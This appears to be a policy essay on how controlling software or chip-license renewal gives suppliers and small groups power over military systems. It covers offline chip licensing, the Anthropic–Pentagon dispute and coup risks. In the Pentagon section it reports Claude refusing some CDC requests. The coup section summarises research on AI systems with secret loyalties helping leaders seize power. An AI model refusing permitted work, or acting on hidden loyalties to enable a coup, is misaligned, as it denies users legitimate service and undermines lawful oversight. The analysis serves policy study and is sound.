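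Many devices install new software only if the manufacturer has signed it, which keeps an enemy from installing a harmful update. If the manufacturer stops signing, a drone can still run the software it has, much as PCs without the new Secure Boot certificates still start. But losing updates could matter quickly in a war where both sides keep changing their equipment. The army could not load a model retrained to recognise the enemy's new vehicles, even if it had done the training itself. Nor could it load new mission data that needed the manufacturer's signature. If the drone also rejected data files past a certain age, it would stop accepting its existing files on a fixed date.

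### Offline licensing

Researchers have worked out expiry in most detail for the chips that run AI models. In offline licensing, a chip works only with an unused license from a regulator. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) credits the idea to two earlier groups, led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp, and describes the simplest version that a chip company could introduce quickly.

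The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but these export controls are hard to enforce because chips are small and work for anyone who plugs them in. If every chip needed regular licenses, a stolen or smuggled one would soon stop working. Regulators could also halt the training of a dangerous AI model by not renewing the licenses for the chips involved.

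Each license is a small file containing a license number, the identity of one chip and an amount of computing, measured in clock cycles, the basic ticks of a chip's operation. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days of continuous work. The chip's firmware then follows these steps:

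1. When the chip starts, or has used up its previous license, it looks in its memory for another.
2. It confirms that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no license passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
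5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can email the chip's identity to the regulator, receive a batch of licenses and load them by hand.

A license that runs out through use has no end date, unlike a certificate. Setting a clock back doesn't extend it, and it stays valid until it is used. Owners could therefore stockpile licenses in case regulators stop issuing them. To limit this, Petrie suggests that regulators require proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. Regulators can halt chips in an emergency only if these reserves are small, but an army would want large reserves.

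The design needs three hardware features. The chip must verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before starting. It must have rollback protection, which prevents a return to older firmware without the license check. It must also record its identity and the licenses it has used in memory that is hard to alter. SoftBank recovered by returning to the previous version, which rollback protection would prevent.

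Petrie inferred from public documentation that the H100, then a leading AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, already had all three features, though it was unclear how much secure memory was free. The paper estimated that engineers could build a first demonstration in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that companies could then install it within a year, even on chips they had already sold. In August 2025, after that year had passed, NVIDIA said that its chips contained no kill switches.

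### Embedded off-switches

The main technical doubt about licensed chips is whether owners could tamper with them. Petrie came to think that firmware alone was too vulnerable to a skilled attacker, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of copies of the license check into the chip's circuits.

Each "security block" is a small circuit that checks licenses and also does a simple but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip. When it needs a new license, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authorizer, the body that approves the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, and if enough blocks stop, the chip's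 results are worthless.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100 chip.

Petrie chose expiry over a kill switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

The new design also makes the owner more dependent on the authorizer. In the firmware version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with another regulator's key in an update. In the 2025 version, the factory builds the public key permanently into the circuit, so nobody can switch the chip to a different authorizer. The owner also cannot collect licenses in advance, because the authorizer cannot sign a number that the block has not yet generated.

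Neither paper reports a working prototype. According to the 2025 paper, new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. The change would also require the cooperation of the leading chip designers.

### NVIDIA's objections

A month before the second paper, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected kill switches as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and said that they create single points of failure. The company pointed out that its chips are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

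Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the authorities decrypt them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

Part of this criticism does not apply to offline licensing. Petrie's designs are public, and a license does not let the regulator read anything on the chip, so offline licensing only loosely resembles the Clipper Chip. Petrie also argues that owners would probably prefer occasional paperwork to a system that lets regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. The parking brake is a better comparison, because a licensed chip stops working when the regulator stops approving it, whatever its owner wants.

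The objection about single points of failure is also serious, though the weak point is the authorizer more than the chip. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the signing key could license any chip, and that destroying every copy of the key would permanently stop all the chips. The proposed safeguards include backup copies in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties approve each license. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate users, much as the Ericsson certificate did.

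The blocks on one chip have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to get their licenses. That is very little data, but a customer that keeps its computers disconnected for security may also worry that the numbers contain hidden information.

Supporters can reply that the mechanism does not have to be perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, favours using such controls alongside ordinary export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a reasonable goal, because partial success against smuggling still helps, but it does not address NVIDIA's complaint that honest customers risk being shut off.

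In 2021, NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to implement, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. The mining limit suggests that NVIDIA could build a license check, but it isn't evidence that doing so would be a good idea.

### American legislation in December 2026

Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips and find out whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that its chips would not reach the Chinese military.

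In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a check of the chip's location through a server at a known place, and it need not be inside the chip. If the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, the company may have to report this to the department, but nothing in the amendment would make the chip stop working.

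The text also says that it does not direct the department to require anything that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only within a certain area.) This is weaker than a ban, since the text leaves the department's other export powers untouched. It also directs the department to study, within two years, stronger ways of preventing unauthorised use. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

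The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. A week earlier, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had described a move to add three export control measures to the defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed chip measures for the final version, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

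Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures, and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June text. The Act was not yet law on 4 December, and its final wording could still differ.

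Some critics find the Chip Security Act too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are much too long.

NVIDIA has moved towards tracking. In November, Newsroom America relayed a report by MIT Technology Review that the company had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of NVIDIA's products. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already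 monitors more than 100,000 chips.

A chip that fails a tracking check keeps working, so tracking does not let NVIDIA or the government disable it by withholding renewal. Turning tracking into licensing would require added firmware or circuits that halt the chip when a report is missing or wrong. NVIDIA has said publicly that it will not build kill switches, and the June text does not direct anyone to require them.

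### Licensed chips in weapons

Both of Petrie's designs suit data centres, where operators keep chips running for long periods. The same license is far less useful in military vehicles and drones, whose computers are off between missions.

In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. A vehicle that starts once a day would need a new license every day, even if each one allowed a week of computing. The secure memory might have room to record only tens or hundreds of licenses over the chip's lifetime. If it had room for 100, the vehicle would fill it in 100 days. Petrie suggests issuing larger licenses so that chips need fewer of them, but that would not help a vehicle that loses the unused part each time it shuts down.

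In the 2025 design, every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers up, so each restart requires contact with the authorizer. If a fleet of drones flies two-hour missions and switches off its computers in between, no drone can restart its AI once the authorizer stops issuing licenses, and the whole fleet loses it within two hours. A data centre with three-day licenses could keep working for up to three days. Petrie proposes using satellite links or hand-carried storage devices to get licenses to chips that have lost their connection, but neither would help if the authorizer refused to sign.

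One variant could give an army a reserve of licenses. It replaces the random number with the block's identity and a running count, so a willing authorizer could work out future numbers and sign licenses for them in advance. But every block on the chip would have to work this way, and Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip for security.

The effect on the weapon depends on what the chip does. If it only recognises vehicles, a pilot could still fly the drone and watch the video. If it also steers, the drone could not take off once the allowance ran out, or would lose control if that happened in flight. A weapons designer would presumably add a reserve for finishing a flight, which Petrie had no reason to include.

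A licensed chip could meet all five conditions for withheld renewal to work. It enforces a periodic check, only the authorizer can renew its license, and it is designed so that the authorizer can refuse. Replacing the chips could take years, and losing their use would matter to any force that had come to rely on its AI.

Each license in the firmware design names a single chip, so the authorizer could refuse one country, one brigade or one vehicle instead of setting one end date for everybody. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular AI models or kinds of work. A foreign authorizer could then let an ally use a model for logistics but not one for targeting. If chips also deactivated outside an approved area, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for smuggled chips, the authorizer could decide where an army may use its AI.

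The requests would give the authorizer military information. A sudden increase in requests could reveal that an army was switching on its equipment before an attack. Under the firmware paper's proposal, regulators could also ask for each chip's owner, purpose and location, which few armies would want to disclose to a foreign government.

A cut-off could affect soldiers even if nobody intended it to. Petrie wants regulators to be able to delay licenses broadly if an AI system shows very dangerous abilities. The delay would target companies training new models, but it could also stop an army that used the same chips, unless the army had an exemption or a reserve.

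Petrie does not settle who should authorize chips, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. A government that licensed its own army's chips would gain little new power over that army abroad, but a foreign government that licensed them would gain a great deal. If a future licensing law kept the June text's exemptions, it would not apply to chips designed for drones. It could still apply to the data centres where an ally runs its larger models, including the model that searches drone video for its command posts.

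## A model with no kill switch: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable a model it had already delivered, even though the model needed no license and the company had no connection to it. Two American courts ruled on the dispute, and their rulings and the evidence behind them are useful for judging whether a supplier can hold power over a system it cannot reach.

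### How the talks failed

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

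Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous fighting and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

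On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from Pentagon work. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March. A few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days. (The California court dates this order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.)

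### The feared shutdown and the evidence

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

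Part of Michael's worry came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael said this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

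The government also pointed to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov. The refusals came from how Anthropic had built the model, not from anyone switching anything off, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

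Anthropic's evidence about what it can do came mainly from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He described the process roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and the companies that provide its cloud computing test the model with requests that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.
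3. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use.
4. From then on the model is static. It doesn't learn or deteriorate, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read what users ask it.
5. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which goes through the same tests before it can replace the old one.

Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block a request or affect the model's answers. The two prohibitions exist only in the contract, because Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them on Pentagon systems. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

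This account comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon did not dispute it, despite having the models on its own systems and every reason to find a flaw. In California it stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future model might contain changes that were hard to detect. Michael had announced an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Anthropic's account is therefore much better supported than a manufacturer's bare denial, such as the one about the F-35.

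It covers only Anthropic, though. Other companies run some of the computers and platforms through which the Pentagon uses Claude, and they could presumably cut off access. Their certificates and licenses can also expire. Where Anthropic runs the computers itself, it can stop a model, as it did after the export-control order of June 2026.

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. In its brief to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) carefully distinguished the two designations. Much of the apparent conflict between the rulings comes from the difference between the two laws.

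On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the designation under section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces. That section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and held that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models.

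Lin ruled that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but she objected to the designation and the much wider ban that came with it.

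She also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

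On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this wording does not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

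The majority then relied on three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic had argued in April that it could not control how the military used a deployed model, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The majority answered, according to Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". So the Pentagon won without showing that Anthropic could access a model already in service.

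The judges also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely without first examining every contractor's use of Claude for a milder solution. Lin had found nothing in the record before her to show that the Pentagon had considered any milder measures.

The two courts disagreed most directly about motive. According to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term, and the majority concluded that the rejection was the cause. Lin concluded from much the same events that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The courts disagreed less about the statutes than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit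 had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. Whitford (2026) reported that she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On her reading, the word does not cover a contractor that openly states its restrictions and enforces them.

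Henderson also argued that under the majority's definition, which counts enforcing a restriction as manipulation, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly be a supply chain risk. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the same label.

Both readings have some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted to cover more than foreign spies. But it also put "manipulate" at the end of a list of hostile acts, so it would be surprising if the word were broad enough to cover ordinary licensing terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicate a different kind of threat.

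Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The latest coverage, from late November, reports no decision on the request, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes.

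### Refusing the next version

If Anthropic had stopped supplying the Pentagon in February, no credential would have expired, and the model already on the Pentagon's systems would have kept working.

The model would still have aged. It would have no information about events after its training unless users supplied it, and newer models, including an enemy's, would overtake it. This resembles withheld renewal, but the loss is gradual and nobody can predict when it will become serious. The nearest comparisons are an F-35 with old mission data and a PC without the new Secure Boot certificates.

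How quickly a model becomes outdated probably depends on its task. A model that summarises reports well this year will do just as well with similar reports next year, but the usefulness of a model that looks for security flaws also depends on what attackers are using. Mythos gives some idea of the difference. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a program to use it for cyber defence. The California court cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it, about six weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a risk. The agency presumably thought the new model could do something its existing tools could not. This is only one case, though, from a field where having the newest model matters more than usual.

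The five conditions for withheld renewal apply to a static model as follows.

| Condition | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system enforces an end date or a periodic check | No | Deployed Claude models have neither |
| The loss matters | Only later | Everything the model does today continues, but improvements stop |
| Only one authority can renew | For Claude, but not for AI models in general | Only Anthropic can train the next Claude, but other companies sell competing models |
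| The user cannot find a replacement in time | Probably not | The old model keeps working during the change |
| The authority can choose not to renew | Mostly | Anthropic could stop supplying models unless a law or contract prevented it |

Most of the Pentagon's protection comes from the model having no expiry date. The 180-day removal order roughly indicates how long the Pentagon thought it might need to replace Claude, though it is an administrative deadline and the real time could be quite different. If Claude had needed a license with 30 days left, and Anthropic had refused to renew it, the Pentagon could have gone 150 days without a replacement. With a static model there is no gap, because the Pentagon can keep using the old model until the new one is ready.

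The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers without Anthropic's consent. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that the Pentagon had many to choose from who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. Switching would still have taken money and staff time, because contractors had built Claude into their own products.

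Anthropic's freedom to refuse had limits too. The government might have used the Defense Production Act to compel it, though Hegseth only raised the possibility. In a post on 27 February, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. An agreement can also oblige a supplier in advance to keep delivering new versions.

One part of the negotiations resembled withheld renewal more than the model itself did. Michael said in a later declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He described this as Anthropic demanding a role in approving operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Either way, Anthropic could have withheld permission by not answering the phone. The model would have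 kept running, but the Pentagon would have had to choose between breaking its contract and giving up that use. Commanders could reasonably dislike this arrangement, even though it gave Anthropic no technical control.

In the end the customer stopped using the model, while Anthropic went to court to keep its government business. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one, and the government expected Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months after the break. The Clearinghouse notes that Anthropic called this contradictory, since the Pentagon was requiring it to supply Claude while banning contractors from using it. The Pentagon could fairly reply that a risk may be tolerable for six months and still be worth removing, and that a sudden stop would have caused the disruption it wanted to avoid. But the episode is not an example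 of a supplier withholding renewal or trying to.

The buyer applied most of the pressure in this dispute. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, calling the company's likely losses "relatively contained" compared with the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

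### Shaping the next version

The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with a supplier's continuing influence over its models, not a refusal to supply them. A supplier that keeps delivering new models can influence what each one will and won't do, so a customer who wants the improvements also has to accept that influence.

According to the opinion, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also trains it on a constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. These trained restrictions are separate from the contractual ban on mass surveillance but could overlap with it. If the Pentagon got the ban deleted from its contract, the next Claude model might still decline to sort through Americans' phone records because its training had made it protective of privacy.

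The majority had a valid point here, because a supplier can limit a system it cannot reach by deciding much of its behaviour before handing it over. The refusal of the CDC's requests is a small example. Static models do not remove this influence, and they make an unwanted restriction harder to correct, since only a new model can change it.

To protect itself, the Pentagon tests each model before use, and it can keep the old model if the new one is worse. Tests should easily find a model that refuses a common kind of request, but they are less likely to find a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, just as ordinary tests missed the end date in Ericsson's software. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. That was a good reason to rule against the government, but it doesn't prove that the tests would catch a restriction that a supplier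 had carefully hidden.

However, the same weakness affects every supplier's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and this lack of trust were together enough to justify the label.

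*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon. Thayer, whose think tank backs the administration in the dispute, argues that a military cannot plan around a critical AI supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and a supplier with declared objections gives more reason for doubt than one without. That doubt justifies preferring another supplier, which even Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but the objections are much weaker evidence of future sabotage. A company that planned to tamper with its models secretly would have little reason to spend months arguing about its restrictions in writing, and a customer that knows the restrictions can test for them.

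The remark about amber connects the two concerns. The Pentagon's right to reject a new version protects it only while the old version is good enough. If a model stays useful for three years, the Pentagon can turn down several successors and wait for one it likes. If the model becomes inadequate in six months, the Pentagon has to accept what Anthropic offers or buy elsewhere. In 2026 it could buy elsewhere, so the majority's argument shows that the Pentagon needs new models, but not that it needs Anthropic's.

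The armed forces, including the F-35 fleet, also use old software more often than the remark implies. AI models are improving much faster than fighter software, so a three-year-old model would be a greater handicap than old fighter software, at least for work like cyber defence. For translating documents or sorting maintenance records, the model's age might hardly matter.

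## Who gains power by controlling renewal

The Pentagon worried about a company outside the armed forces. Renewal could also decide a struggle inside a country, when part of an army turns against the government or a leader turns against the law. The argument runs as follows:

1. Automated forces need current credentials to operate.
2. A small group controls renewal.
3. That group can renew the credentials of some units and refuse others.
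4. The refused units cannot find a substitute in time.
5. The group therefore decides which forces can act.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers from their own armies, quotes Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup. By that definition, a coup begins with the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to push the government out of the rest. If the argument holds, the office that renews credentials is such a segment.

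### Testing the premises

The claim that automated forces need credentials is mostly a forecast. An army without its encrypted GPS keys can still drive and shoot, the Claude models on Pentagon systems have no end date, and licensed chips exist only as proposals. Designers could leave expiry out of automated weapons, but they have a good reason to include it. Whoever captures a drone that flies and aims by itself may be able to use it without the trained crew that a tank needs.

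Control over renewal can matter in a coup even if only part of the army depends on credentials. Quinlivan notes that a force guarding a regime only has to be able to engage and perhaps defeat disloyal units near the most important places, not win a civil war. The number that matters is therefore how many units in and around the capital would stop if their credentials expired.

A large army employs many people to run its networks, and any of them might refuse an improper order. But only a small group controls renewal, because organisations usually guard signing keys closely and let few people issue credentials. Requiring several people to approve each credential protects against theft, but it also lets any one of them block a renewal.

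In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, attempted a coup that almost succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan attributes this to Kzar's position as the regime's only security chief. Iraq's security agencies multiplied afterwards.

Control of renewal could also reduce the number of people a plot needs. Quinlivan explains that trained officers who expect to fight a regime's guards want several times the guards' strength. They have to recruit more units and exchange more messages, which makes discovery more likely. If the plotters can disable the guards' vehicles, they need fewer units. Suppose each commander who joins has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away. The chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent with ten commanders and 14 per cent with three.

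The type of credential partly determines whether the group that controls renewal can favour some units over others. A shared key or a hard-coded date disables friends' and opponents' units alike, whereas a certificate or chip license that names one machine lets the issuer choose which machines keep working.

A group that controls renewal may find it hard to know which units to refuse. Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, created a force called the Defense Companies to protect his rule and put his brother Rifaat in command. By early 1984, after the president had fallen seriously ill, they were the largest force in Damascus and he suspected that Rifaat wanted his job. A few years earlier, an official who ranked Syria's units by loyalty would probably have put the Defense Companies near the top. Short lifetimes ease this problem, because a group that renews every three days can reconsider its decisions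 about twice a week. It can also demand a pledge of support before each renewal, though that may push undecided commanders to the other side.

Units refused renewal would look for ways around the expiry. They could use older weapons, take working equipment from another unit or, as SoftBank did, reinstall software that lacks the check. Whether they manage it in time depends on how long the crisis lasts. In *Endgames*, a book about how armies respond to uprisings, Bou Nassif notes that the final crisis of a dictatorship can take a few days, as in Romania in December 1989, or a few weeks, as in Egypt in early 2011. East Germany's took months. Engineers who needed three weeks to remove an expiry check would have been too late in Romania but would have had plenty of time in East Germany.

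Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion overstates the power of the group, who can stop forces but cannot command any. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, concluded that headquarters staff could launch a coup against Saddam Hussein but could not sustain it without combat units close to Baghdad. The staff of a renewal office would be in the same position. A unit whose weapons still worked could also drive to the office and force them to issue credentials.

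The group therefore needs an ally with working weapons, but perhaps not a large one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Withholding renewal is one way to do that.

A group that controls renewal may also find it hard to stay neutral. If a foreign supplier controls renewal and both the president and a rebellious general ask for new credentials, renewing for both helps the side with more machines, while refusing both helps the side with more soldiers.

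### Lawful and unlawful uses

If a battalion mutinied and surrounded parliament, a lawful government could stop the battalion's automated vehicles without firing a shot by letting its credentials lapse. A president who wanted to close parliament could do the same to a battalion that refused to help, and the software would work the same way in both cases.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described a related problem in controlling nuclear weapons, the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from the capital prevents unauthorised use, but disables the weapon if an enemy destroys the capital before anyone sends the code. Similarly, shortening a credential's lifetime limits unauthorised use but makes the system more likely to fail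 when its proper operators need it. The patrol vessel posed the same dilemma because it had to work out of contact, yet become useless soon after capture.

The two sides in a coup disagree about who the proper authority is, whereas the dilemma assumes that everyone agrees. When certificates have short lifetimes, weapons keep working only while whoever runs the renewal office continues to approve them. This protects a country against mutinous officers but exposes it to a lawless leader. Long lifetimes do the reverse, so a government that sets the lifetime is partly choosing which danger it takes more seriously, and the people choosing may include that leader.

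### Soldiers who refuse and machines that stop

Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, think AI far more capable than the systems of that time could make coups easier in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues worry about replacing soldiers because, as they note, soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and a leader with obedient machines would not need soldiers' help.

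Withheld renewal is not among these three dangers, and none of the report's recommendations deals with expiring credentials. The closest recommendation is a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that humans control and that works independently of the AI's own judgment, in case the weapons attempt a coup.

The report also proposes dividing command, so that different officers control different weapons or several people must approve orders to a large group. Suppose 20 officers command 50 drones each. No one person can order all 1,000 into action, but an office that renews all the drones' credentials can disable any officer's 50. Dividing command makes it harder for a leader to use the whole force, but a leader who controls that office can still disable the parts that would resist.

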